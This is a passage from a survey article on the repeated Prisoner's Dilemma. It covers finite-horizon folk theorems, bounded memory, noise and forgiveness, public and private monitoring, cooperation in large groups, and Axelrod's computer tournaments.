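The kind of doubt matters, however. If each player instead thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, a cooperative equilibrium exists, but so does one without lasting cooperation. If only one player has such doubts, both defect throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin found that suitably chosen doubts can support any payoffs in the folk theorem's range. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, show that a small chance that a player is indifferent among all outcomes can support all of these payoffs. Doubt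 about whether the other player follows tit-for-tat is unusual because it makes cooperation unavoidable in a long game. Andreoni and Miller tested this prediction with people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

### Stage games with several equilibria

Backward induction determines play in the last round only because the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob have a third move, E. If both choose E, each gets 2, and if only one does, both get 0. Both choosing E is then an equilibrium, as is both defecting. Over ten rounds, they can plan to cooperate seven times and then choose E three times, and to defect for the rest of the game if either departs from the plan. A player who defects in round 7 gains 2 but then loses 1 in each of the last three rounds, for a net loss of 1. Neither player gains by deviating in the last three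 rounds, because both the reward and the punishment are equilibria of the one-shot game. Each player averages 2.7, and the average approaches 3 as the game gets longer.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for finite games. Under weak conditions, subgame-perfect equilibria of a sufficiently long finite game can come arbitrarily close to any feasible and individually rational average payoffs. The main condition is that each player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-shot game. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed exactly what is required: one player must have two equilibrium payoffs, threats against that player must be able to create two for the next player, and so on through the group. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma does not meet this requirement because neither player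 has two equilibrium payoffs.

In their 1998 synthesis, Benoît and Krishna treat any repeated game as a finite game followed by an end-game. Players can sustain cooperation if the end-game has several equilibria whose payoffs differ enough to reward or punish earlier play. Doubt about the partner or a willingness to accept slightly less than the best payoff can also create such an end-game.

### Limited memory

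Another solution is to limit the strategies that players can carry out. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, each of which prescribes a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat and Grim trigger need only two states each, but in an n-round game, cooperating for n − 1 rounds and then defecting requires n states, because the machine has to count. If both players have fewer than n states, mutual Grim trigger is an equilibrium under the standard payoffs. A machine that ever defects against a steady cooperator must do so by round n − 1, and defecting in that round gains 2 but loses 2 in the last round, so the machine gains nothing overall. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that the inductive argument relies on intermediate strategies that neither player can implement.

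Abraham Neyman found in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation can survive much looser limits on machine size. For any whole number k, if a game of n rounds is long enough and both players' machines have between n^(1/k) and n^k states, some equilibrium gives each player within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. Many of these machines could count the rounds, so cooperation survives only if following the equilibrium uses up the memory they would need for counting. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman adds that only one player needs to be limited, as long as the size of that player's machine grows less than exponentially with the length of the game. Once both machines exceed a certain exponential size, the equilibria are the same as with no limit.

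Memory can also be costly instead of limited. If Ann discounts by 0.9 a round, defecting in round 50 of 50 is worth only about 0.01 to her at the start, so a cost of keeping count just above that would outweigh the gain. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, use such costs to explain cooperation in finite games. The argument works only if the small memory that tit-for-tat needs costs nothing. If every memory state has a cost, a player facing tit-for-tat can save by always cooperating, which removes the threat of retaliation. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) describes a related result by Ariel Rubinstein for endless games. When players prefer the simpler of two machines that earn the same, a strengthened form of equilibrium rules out lasting mutual cooperation.

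### Almost-best replies

Roy Radner relaxed the requirement that players choose their best replies. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. If Ann and Bob both play Grim trigger for ten rounds, the best deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 2 in total, or 0.2 a round. Over 100 rounds it gains only 0.02 a round, so any ε above zero is enough if the game is long enough. Radner applied the idea to cartels in a 1980 paper, *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (2009). Firms that settle for nearly best replies can keep a cartel going for any given time if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms.

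Benoît and Krishna note that a small average loss may add up to a large total. A limit on the total loss has a similar problem near the end of the game, because Ann gives up 2 of the 5 points still available to her when she cooperates in the last round. Halpern and Pass justify the tolerance on the grounds that finding a better strategy and switching to it takes effort. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes a different equilibrium concept, in which a player follows Grim trigger with the same probability after every history. Players then cannot plan to defect only in the last round, and cooperation can survive if the game is long enough.

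### Known last rounds, unlikely next rounds and single long games

A known last round and a low chance of continuing both weaken reciprocity. Raising the chance of continuing enough restores cooperation, but adding rounds to a game of known length does not. At δ = 1/2, a game lasts only two rounds on average, yet Grim trigger can just sustain cooperation because another round might always follow. Under the standard assumptions, a game fixed at a million rounds has no cooperative equilibrium.

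An upper limit on a game's length is enough to start backward induction if the limit is common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper and a customer who can work out that they will never make more than 10¹² transactions. A game with a constant δ has no such limit. But if the chance of continuing falls over time, cooperation may unravel even without a last round. Benoît and Krishna consider discount factors that start near 1 and fall towards 1/2, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −3 for being exploited. If the temptation payoff is 5, Grim trigger needs a δ of at least 0.6. The discount factor eventually falls below that, and permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome. If the temptation payoff is 4, the threshold is 1/2, the discount factor stays above it, and sufficiently patient players can cooperate.

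The number of steps in a single long Markov game may be a poor measure of the scope for reciprocity. To deter defection, the partner must be able to notice it and take back at least what the defector gained before play ends, which is harder when detection is slow. A fisher who empties the lake, for example, escapes retaliation however many seasons remain. But the last steps of a Markov game need not form a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they have both a good and a bad equilibrium, players can reward earlier cooperation with the good one and punish defection with the bad one within a single game.

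### Capable players who know the length

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it may seem unfortunate for cooperation to result from deficiencies of knowledge or ability. Highly capable selfish agents lack some of these deficiencies. In a ten-round game, an agent can carry out any strategy with 1,023 memory states, one for each possible record of the partner's earlier moves, so memory limits would not constrain a highly capable agent. A 100-round game would take more than 10³⁰ states, so Neyman's result could formally still apply, but only if equilibrium play filled the agent's memory so completely that the agent could not count to 100, which is implausible. A capable agent may still cooperate with a limited partner. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes an equilibrium in which a player whose payoff is reduced for using memory plays tit-for-tat, and a player who can use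 memory without penalty cooperates until the last round and then defects.

Almost-best replies are an even weaker basis for cooperation between such agents. An agent that maximises its payoff exactly will defect in the last round to gain the extra 2 points. It can find that deviation with almost no effort, and a partner who anticipates the defection will defect a round earlier.

The folk theorem for games with several equilibria already assumes perfect reasoning, so it applies in full, but it depends on the game the agents face. The agents could also renegotiate their threats, since in the example with E both players would rather choose E than carry out the punishment. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, found that as games get longer, the payoffs from equilibria immune to renegotiation converge either to a single point or to a set of efficient outcomes.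 Cooperation is safer if one ending favours Ann and another favours Bob, because the punishment can then benefit the victim.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, doubt about the partner is the most robust of the four repairs, because an agent can reason perfectly and still be unsure whom it faces. In a 100-round game, a 0.5% chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is enough in the one-sided calculation. This repair fails if it is common knowledge that both agents are selfish maximisers, for example because each can inspect the other's objective and reasoning. Even when it works, selfish agents defect near the end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found this pattern in Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated more than half the time through round 9 of 10 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6, however, still cooperated 57% of the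 time in the last round.

Agents with no such doubts can change the incentives instead. In *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli et al., 2026), players can pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary after each round and get it back at the end unless they deviate. Ann gains 2 by defecting in the last round, so a deposit larger than 2 deters her. She pays it voluntarily because Bob would defect if she refused. The scheme can work in a Prisoner's Dilemma of only two or three rounds, and *Refundable Deposits* also applies it to a shared resource whose stock changes over time. No player has to make a binding promise, but the intermediary must reliably follow the refund rule.

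## Theory for mistakes and hidden actions

The results so far assume that players carry out the moves they intend and see each other's moves correctly. In practice, a player may defect by accident, misread a cooperative move, or see only a rough indicator of others' moves, such as a market price. This noise is a particular problem for reciprocators because they base their moves on what they observe. They may punish a partner who did nothing wrong, and the partner may then retaliate.

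### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat, and Ann defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C | C | D (slip) | C | D | C |
| Bob | C | C | C | D | C | D |

This is the familiar alternation, in which both players average 2.5 instead of 3. Only another mistake can end it. If the player about to defect cooperates by accident, cooperation returns. If the player about to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until the next mistake.

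Now suppose every move goes wrong with the same probability ε, however small. In each round, each player intends to copy the other's previous move, but chance may flip either move. For each of the four outcomes, the probabilities of reaching it from the four possible previous outcomes add up to 1. A process with this property spends equal time in every state in the long run, so the players average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

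The error rate affects only how quickly this happens. If ε is 1%, the probability that Ann cooperates in round t is ½ + ½ × 0.98^t, which falls to 57% by round 100. Two players with a δ of 0.9 still average about 2.90, because most of their game takes place before cooperation has fallen far. At δ = 0.99 they average only about 2.53. Tit-for-tat thus does worst in long relationships, which are otherwise the most favourable to reciprocity.

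### How much forgiveness is safe

A generous tit-for-tat player forgives each defection with a fixed probability g. More forgiveness ends feuds sooner, but too much makes defection profitable. To find the limit on g, suppose Bob plays this strategy, mistakes are rare and Ann hardly discounts the future. Since Bob looks only at her last move, Ann has three plans to compare: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate.

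If Ann always defects, she meets cooperation with probability g and earns gT + (1 − g)P a round. This is no better than R when

g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P),

which is 1/2. If she defects once and then cooperates, she gains T − R at first. In the next round Bob retaliates with probability 1 − g, and she loses R − S if he does. The detour does not pay when

g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 1/3. If it doesn't pay once, alternating doesn't pay either. The greatest safe forgiveness is the smaller of the two limits, min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}, or 1/3 with the standard payoffs.

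When both players forgive a third of defections, a mistake leads to two further defections on average before one of them forgives. With a 1% mistake rate, each player's average payoff is about 2.97 per round. This average approaches 3 as mistakes become rarer, while for tit-for-tat it stays at 2.25.

Impatience lowers the limit because Bob's retaliation comes one round late. The second condition becomes g ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ), so he can forgive about 26% of defections at δ = 0.9. He can forgive none at δ = 2/3, the lowest value at which mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. Generosity does not make the strategy subgame perfect either, since after mutual defection each player would gain by always cooperating in the next round instead of one time in three.

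### Win-stay, lose-shift

Players can also recover from mistakes without forgiving at random. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats their last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. The player therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C | D (slip) | D | C |
| Bob | C | C | D | C |
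| Payoffs | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Ann gets 5 for her slip and defects again, while Bob gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the slip. Cooperation also recovers if Bob misreads a cooperative move, but it takes one round longer. If players carry out 1% of their moves incorrectly, each averages about 2.95.

The table also shows the strategy's weakness. Ann's slip brought her 5 + 1 over two rounds, the same as she would have earned by cooperating twice, so she would have lost nothing by defecting on purpose. To deter deliberate defection, 2R must exceed T + P. With the standard payoffs the two are equal, and any discounting makes defection profitable, since Ann gains 2 now and loses 2δ in the next round. If T were 4 instead of 5, mutual win-stay, lose-shift would be subgame perfect for δ ≥ 1/2. The proof by Kalai and colleagues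 that purely reactive threats are not credible does not apply to this strategy, because its players respond to their own last move as well as their partner's.

*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that the stability of cooperative strategies also depends on whether players move at the same time or take turns. When they move at the same time, win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if errors are rare enough and the benefit of help is large enough relative to its cost. When they take turns, every stable cooperative strategy based only on the previous round requires players to cooperate with a particular probability after mutual defection, and none of these strategies is evolutionarily stable.

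Players who remember two rounds can restore cooperation more carefully. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes a strategy in which players normally follow tit-for-tat but, after defecting by accident, temporarily do the opposite of what their partner last did. If Ann slips, she defects again while Bob retaliates, then cooperates while he defects once more, and after that both cooperate. Each earns 6 over the three disrupted rounds, so Ann gains nothing over Bob. This recovery needs neither randomization nor a concession that a steady defector could exploit, but Ann must know that the mistake was hers. If Bob has misread her move, he waits for her to make amends, but she sees no reason to.

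### A shared but imperfect signal

In *Noncooperative collusion under imperfect price information* (1982), a working paper that became a 1984 article in *Econometrica*, Edward Green and Robert Porter studied players who can never see each other's moves. Firms in a cartel agree to restrict output, but each sees only the market price, so it can't tell whether a low price comes from another firm's overproduction or from weak demand. Whenever the price falls below an agreed level, the firms start a price war of fixed length, then restrict output again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, but they still fight a price war whenever demand falls far enough, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

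Game theorists call this public monitoring, because all players see the same imperfect signal. The cost of punishing on such evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose a bad signal appears 10% of the time when Ann and Bob both cooperate and 50% of the time when one of them defects, and let L be the total future payoff that each loses after a bad signal. Defection gains 2 now and raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.4, so it does not pay if 0.4L is at least 2. L must therefore be at least 5. But bad signals also appear in 10% of rounds in which nobody has defected, so the threat costs each player at least 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 a round. The best average under symmetric punishment is

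3 − 0.1 × 2/0.4 = 2.5.

The discount factor does not appear in this formula. Patience matters only for whether a loss of 5 is possible, which requires δ to be at least about 0.77. Above that, more patient players can punish less often, or more briefly relative to the length of their game, but they need the same L. Better evidence reduces the average loss per round. If bad signals appeared in only 1% of cooperative rounds and still followed 50% of defections, players would lose about 0.04 a round.

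At δ = 0.9, Ann and Bob can reach exactly 2.5 if each bad signal triggers permanent defection with probability 37%, decided by a random draw they both see. If they instead use a price war of fixed length, it must last at least five rounds to deter cheating. With five rounds, each averages about 2.46 from the start of the game. A bad signal arrives after ten cooperative rounds on average, so in the long run they spend a third of their time punishing each other, although neither ever cheats.

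### Signals that identify the defector

The loss arises because a bad signal does not show who defected, so both players have to suffer. Now suppose there are two kinds of bad signal, each appearing in 5% of cooperative rounds. If Ann defects, the first kind appears 45% of the time and the second stays at 5%, and the reverse holds if Bob defects. Bad signals are as frequent as before, but the players can respond to the first kind by having Ann cooperate for a while as Bob defects. In each such round she loses 3 points and he gains 2, so the pair loses 1 point, compared with 4 in a round of mutual defection.

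Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved in 1994 that sufficiently patient players can eliminate nearly all of the loss under such conditions. Their result mainly requires that a change in one player's behaviour affect the signal probabilities differently from a change in the other's, which takes at least three different signals when each player has two moves. The payoff that must be transferred to deter one defection stays fixed, while the value of the whole relationship grows with patience. Patient players can therefore deter defection with small shifts in favour of one player or the other, around a plan just short of full cooperation. Average payoffs approach 3, and a folk theorem holds again.

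Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, work through a case that fails the requirement. There are only two signals, and the bad one appears 10% of the time under mutual cooperation, 20% after one defection and 90% when both defect. If the players do not randomize, their best equal payoff is 1, however patient they are. Randomizing raises it slightly, to about 1.04. A defection is hard to detect when the partner cooperates but very easy when the partner defects, so players can monitor each other better by sometimes defecting on purpose, though this means giving up some cooperation.

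### Signals that only one player sees

Monitoring is private when each player sees a different signal. In George Stigler's standard example, firms offer customers secret discounts, and each firm observes only its own sales. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of these games to the lack of common information. After a bad public signal, both firms know that a price war has begun, but a firm that receives a bad private signal does not know what its rival has seen or is about to do.

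Suppose Ann and Bob play Grim trigger, and each occasionally misreads the other's move, with independent errors. Both cooperate in round 1, but Bob thinks he has seen a defection. The plan called for Ann to cooperate, so he concludes that he has misread her. She has probably seen him cooperate and will go on cooperating. Punishing her would start permanent mutual defection, so he does better to ignore what he saw. But if Bob ignores every apparent defection, Ann can defect without being punished.

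More accurate signals do not solve this problem, because Bob bases his conclusion on the plan, regardless of how often he misreads signals. Cavounidis and colleagues, following earlier work by Hitoshi Matsushima, explain that players who receive independent signals and do not randomize cannot reward or punish each other. For either player to have a reason to act on a signal, at least one of them must be indifferent between several courses of action.

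Cooperation is easier when players' signals nearly always agree, but the type of strategy then matters. *Coordination failure in repeated games (2006)*, by George Mailath and Stephen Morris, examines strategies designed for public signals when the signals become slightly private. A rule such as "defect if there was a bad signal in the last five rounds" has bounded recall, so a disagreement about what happened disappears after five rounds. Under Grim trigger, a disagreement about round 3 can still matter in round 300. As Mailath and Olszewski (2008) summarise in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, equilibria in which every deviation strictly lowers the deviator's payoff survive any slight privacy of the signals if players have bounded recall. They typically do not survive if recall is unbounded. The paper then proves that strategies with bounded recall are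 enough for the folk theorem when monitoring is perfect.

Players may also be able to report their signals to each other after every round. The reports form a public record on which both can base their next moves, but each player must have a reason to report truthfully. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2023) gives conditions under which a folk theorem holds in this setting, with equilibria in which deviating makes a player strictly worse off.

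### Equilibria that need no beliefs

Without communication, Bob seems to need to estimate everything Ann may have seen, including what she thinks he has seen, and this estimate becomes more complicated every round. Ely and Välimäki (1999, published 2002) and, separately, Michele Piccione avoided this problem for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their equilibria, each player randomizes so that the partner is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bob then does not need to estimate what Ann has seen or thinks, because both moves are best replies in every case.

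Here is an equilibrium of this kind for the standard payoffs at δ = 0.9. Each player independently misreads the other's move 10% of the time, and the payoffs are averages that do not reveal the partner's move. Both players cooperate in round 1. After that, Bob cooperates with the probabilities below, and Ann follows the same rule.

| Bob's last move | What Bob saw Ann do | Probability that Bob cooperates next |
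|---|---|---|
| C | C | 1 |
| C | D | 0.83 |
| D | C | 0.09 |
| D | D | 0 |

Suppose Bob is about to cooperate. If Ann defects, she gets 5 instead of 3, but the chance that he cooperates in the next round falls from about 98% to about 85%. Her payoff over the rest of the game is 16.25 higher when Bob is about to cooperate than when he is about to defect. The fall lowers her later payoff by 0.9 × 0.137 × 16.25 = 2, which cancels her gain from defecting. She is also indifferent when Bob is about to defect. She is therefore willing to randomize as the equilibrium requires, which keeps Bob indifferent too.

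The players average 2.75, the same as symmetric punishment would yield with a public signal that is bad 10% of the time under cooperation and 90% of the time after a defection. As misreadings become rarer, the average approaches 3. Ely and Välimäki proved that patient players with accurate enough private signals can reach any feasible and individually rational payoffs.

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, turned the idea into a general definition. An equilibrium is belief-free if, after every history, each player's strategy for the rest of the game is a best reply whatever the partner has seen. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring (2016)* adds that the strategy would remain optimal even if the player learned the partner's whole history. Ely and colleagues allow the set of optimal moves to change from round to round, as long as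 it does not depend on what either player has seen. They also show that simple two-state machines can carry out such equilibria. The strategy in the table is an example, with one state for cooperating and one for defecting.

These equilibria have limits. With the standard payoffs, the scheme in the table cannot support cooperation at any δ if players misread more than two moves in seven. Matsushima overcame this limit for independent signals by adding a review phase, in which players judge each other on many rounds at once so that chance errors largely average out. His folk theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma holds even when signals are only minimally informative. Ely and colleagues found that in most games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma, belief-free equilibria cannot reach all the payoffs of the folk theorem even as noise vanishes.

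Much later, Sugaya (2022) proved in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that the folk theorem holds for nearly all two-player games with private monitoring, provided that each player can receive enough different signals. The players don't need to communicate or share a source of randomness. This largely settles which payoffs are possible in the two-player case.

It is less clear whether real agents could use such equilibria, because many of them require knowing exactly how patient the partner is. In the example above, Bob must overlook 83% of apparent defections if Ann's δ is 0.9 and 92% if it is 0.95. If he overlooks 83% when her δ is really 0.95, she strictly prefers to cooperate in every round, whatever she sees, so he gains by defecting.

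Cavounidis and colleagues study strategies that remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor, which they call Blackwell equilibria. With perfect monitoring, this requirement rules out almost no equilibrium payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because threats such as Grim trigger give players a strict incentive to comply. With public signals and no shared coin, players can in general no longer randomize except by playing a one-shot equilibrium, so the small gain from 1 to 1.04 disappears. If private signals are independent and every signal is always possible, permanent defection is the only remaining outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They acknowledge that exact independence is a special case and leave open what happens when private signals are correlated. Still, the result gives a designer good reason to prefer a public record, even a noisy one, to elaborate inference from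 private observations. Learning agents that see only part of their environment face the same choice.

### Anonymous partners

Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that a finite community can sustain cooperation even if its members meet a different stranger in every round and cannot recognise anyone. It can do so if each member who meets a defector defects against everyone from then on. If Ann defects against Bob, both of them defect in the next round, and their partners do so in the round after. Defection eventually spreads to everyone Ann meets. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so defection takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone in a community of 1,000. Larger communities therefore need more patient members.

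The harder part is getting people to pass the defection on. Bob might prefer to accept his loss and keep cooperating, which would slow the collapse of a community he still benefits from. Kandori's construction rules this out if players lose enough by cooperating with a defector. Glenn Ellison removed that condition in 1994 by adjusting the severity of the punishment. One of his methods treats the game as several separate games played in rotation. With three games, a defection in round 1 affects only rounds 4, 7, 10 and so on, which lowers the effective discount factor from δ to δ³. The community can choose the number of games so that its members are willing both to cooperate and to punish. Ellison also showed that a signal seen by everyone can end a punishment and restore cooperation. This matters when people make mistakes, because under permanent contagion one accidental defection eventually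 ends cooperation throughout the community.

A few members who always defect also threaten cooperation, because they set off the contagion whatever the others do. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) report in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that their earlier work on this case found that cooperation depends on how quickly information spreads. After one round, the members collectively know enough to identify every persistent defector, but each holds a different piece of that knowledge.

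### Large groups

When many people share one dilemma, such as the upkeep of a common pasture, a member who withholds cooperation to punish a defector also hurts everyone else. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied this problem in 1988 with an evolutionary model in which reciprocators cooperate only if enough others did so in the previous round. Defectors prosper among reciprocators who tolerate several of them, while reciprocators who tolerate none benefit only in groups made up entirely of reciprocators, which become rare as group size increases. When 90% of a population are reciprocators, one of them has a 90% chance of meeting another in a random pair, but only a 14% chance of joining nineteen other reciprocators in a random group of twenty. Boyd and Richerson concluded that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become very restrictive in large groups.

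When selfish players can choose any strategy, the limits on cooperation depend on what they can observe. Sugaya and Wolitzky begin with a group that hears a single alarm after any round in which somebody defected. Without mistakes, this is enough to sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because each member's defection would certainly set off the alarm. But if each member defects by accident 1% of the time, a member's own move affects the alarm only when nobody else has defected by accident. The chance of that is 91% in a group of ten, 37% in a group of a hundred, and about 1 in 23,000 in a group of a thousand.

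Earlier theorems showed that cooperation fails in large groups if patience and the available signals stay fixed as the group grows. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring (2014)* proves a version of this result for signals that satisfy differential privacy, meaning that no single player's action changes the signal probabilities by much. Players in such games must play close to a one-shot equilibrium in every round.

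Sugaya and Wolitzky allow group size, patience and information to vary together. They measure information by channel capacity, C, the largest amount that the signal can reveal about what all the players did, in the sense used in communication engineering. Their first theorem covers any group of N players whose actions are subject to independent noise. In every Nash equilibrium, the average one-round gain that players forgo by not defecting is at most proportional to

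√(C / ((1 − δ)N)).

If (1 − δ)N is much larger than C, this gain is close to zero and play is nearly the same as in a one-shot game. When the number of possible signals is fixed, as with a simple alarm, a group that doubles in size needs a game about twice as long to keep the same scope for cooperation. If each member has a separate signal, such as a rating on eBay or Airbnb, C grows with the group, so a larger group does not need a longer game. The square root comes from *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), which derives a general limit on how strongly imperfect monitoring can motivate players. In a longer game, each review can carry larger rewards and punishments, but it must also combine evidence from more rounds, so any one action has less effect on the result.

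The bound concerns the average player, so it does not rule out cooperation in a large group where few members are tempted to deviate. In one of the examples from 2026, a single seller chooses the quality of a product for many buyers. Only the seller gains by deviating, so a signal about the seller is enough to sustain cooperation with any number of buyers.

The second theorem shows that public audits of randomly chosen members are enough for a folk theorem if (1 − δ)N log N becomes small relative to C. This condition differs from the one for failure only by a factor of log N, so the first theorem is nearly exact. The proof requires separate signals about each player, and Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether the result holds without them.

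Their third theorem concerns collective punishment, in which everyone's future payoffs rise and fall together, as in a price war. Unless players are exponentially patient relative to the size of the group, such punishment cannot motivate them, even if everyone sees every outcome. Suppose each of 100 members defects by accident 10% of the time and would gain g by defecting deliberately. If the group punishes itself whenever it counts more than 10 defections, it does so in 42% of rounds, and each member loses about 4g a round on average from the punishment needed to deter defection. If it waits for more than 20, it hardly ever punishes, and the average loss falls to about 1g. But one member's choice then so rarely determines whether the group punishes that the penalty has to be about 1,200g, and only players who expect to interact for a very long time have that much to lose.

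Auditing one random member a round and punishing only that member for a defection lowers payoffs far less. A penalty of 125g is enough, and it reduces each member's payoff by an average of 0.125g a round. Some or all of the penalty can go to the other members instead of being wasted.

David Hume, whose two farmers failed to help each other with the harvest, also thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand could not. Each of the two neighbours knows that the project would end if he didn't do his share. Sugaya and Wolitzky's results support Hume's doubt about a thousand people if the only threat is that the project will end, but not if they can watch and punish each other individually. They give the example of the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors each member's sales and punishes violators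 by fining them, seizing their syrup and, eventually, taking their farms. Its members do not appear to fear that one cheat will start a price war.

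## Computer tournaments and simulated evolution

Theory shows that patient players can sustain cooperation in many ways, but it gives little guidance on which strategy to choose before meeting an unknown partner. In 1979 Axelrod invited specialists to submit computer programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had the programs play one another. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes this tournament, a larger one that followed, and a simulation in which successful programs multiply.

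### The first tournament

Fourteen entries came from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random, with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Axelrod ran the schedule five times and ranked the programs by average score. Mutual cooperation in every round of a match earns each player 600 points, and mutual defection in every round earns each player 200.

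Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with an average score of 504. It cannot outscore any single partner, because it defects only in reply to a defection. The partner can be at most one unanswered defection ahead, so a match ends with the scores either equal or 5 points apart in the partner's favour. Tit-for-tat lost by 236 to 241 to JOSS, a version of tit-for-tat that also defects after 10% of the partner's cooperative moves. JOSS's first unprovoked defection, in round 6, set off alternating retaliation, and its second, in round 25, turned this into mutual defection for the rest of the match. JOSS scored badly despite winning the match, and it had similar trouble with other retaliatory strategies.

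Axelrod found that a single property, niceness, separated the high scorers from the low ones. A "nice" program never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Entrants knew that every match would last 200 rounds, so by backward induction they should have defected throughout. But an entrant who doubted that the others would reason this way had good reason to cooperate, and nice programs earned about 600 points from one another.

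Since the nice programs did equally well among themselves, their ranking depended on their matches with the other programs. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.) The figures below come from that table and compare tit-for-tat with FRIEDMAN, an entry that played Grim trigger.

| Partner | Tit-for-tat's score | Grim trigger's score |
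|---|---|---|
| The eight nice programs (average) | 599 | 599 |
| GRAASKAMP | 597 | 307 |
| DOWNING | 597 | 207 |
| Four other programs (average) | 286 | 300 |
| Random | 441 | 598 |
| Average of all 15 matches | 504 | 473 |

DOWNING estimates how often its partner cooperates after each of its own two moves, then chooses the moves that would give it the highest long-run score. It initially assumes that its partner does not react, so it defects in the first two rounds. Because tit-for-tat retaliated quickly and returned to cooperation just as quickly, DOWNING calculated that it would score more by cooperating. Grim trigger never cooperated again after the same two defections, so DOWNING could gain nothing by switching to cooperation. Grim trigger did score more than tit-for-tat against the random program, but not by enough to make up for the points it lost with DOWNING.

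An even more forgiving program, tit for two tats, would have won if anyone had submitted it. It defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. Axelrod had sent it to entrants as a sample.

### The second tournament

The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists. Entrants could use the results of the first tournament to design their programs (Axelrod 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). They did not know how long the matches would be, only that each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last (δ of about 0.997). Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Only Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, and it won again.

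Entrants to the second tournament had drawn conflicting lessons from the first. Thirty-nine of the programs were nice, and nearly all of these were somewhat forgiving. Other entrants tried to exploit that forgiveness. TESTER, for example, defects in round 1. If the partner ever retaliates, it cooperates as an apology and plays tit for tat from then on. Otherwise it cooperates twice and then defects in every other round. Since it never defects twice in a row, a tit-for-two-tats player never punishes it, and averages 1.5 points a round to TESTER's 4. Tit for two tats, which would have won the first tournament, came 24th in the second. But TESTER came 46th, because it lost more to programs that retaliated than it gained from those that did not.

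Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear, so that partners could easily recognise it and see that exploiting it would fail. He also recalculated the results for six hypothetical tournaments, each with a very different mix of the same entries. Tit-for-tat won five and came second in the other.

### Rerunning the second tournament

The result of a single tournament can depend partly on chance, since some programs make random choices. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original Fortran code of all 63 programs, including the random one, and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Because Axelrod's code for running the matches is lost and the published account lists only four of the five match lengths, they inferred the fifth, 156 rounds, from the reported average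 length.

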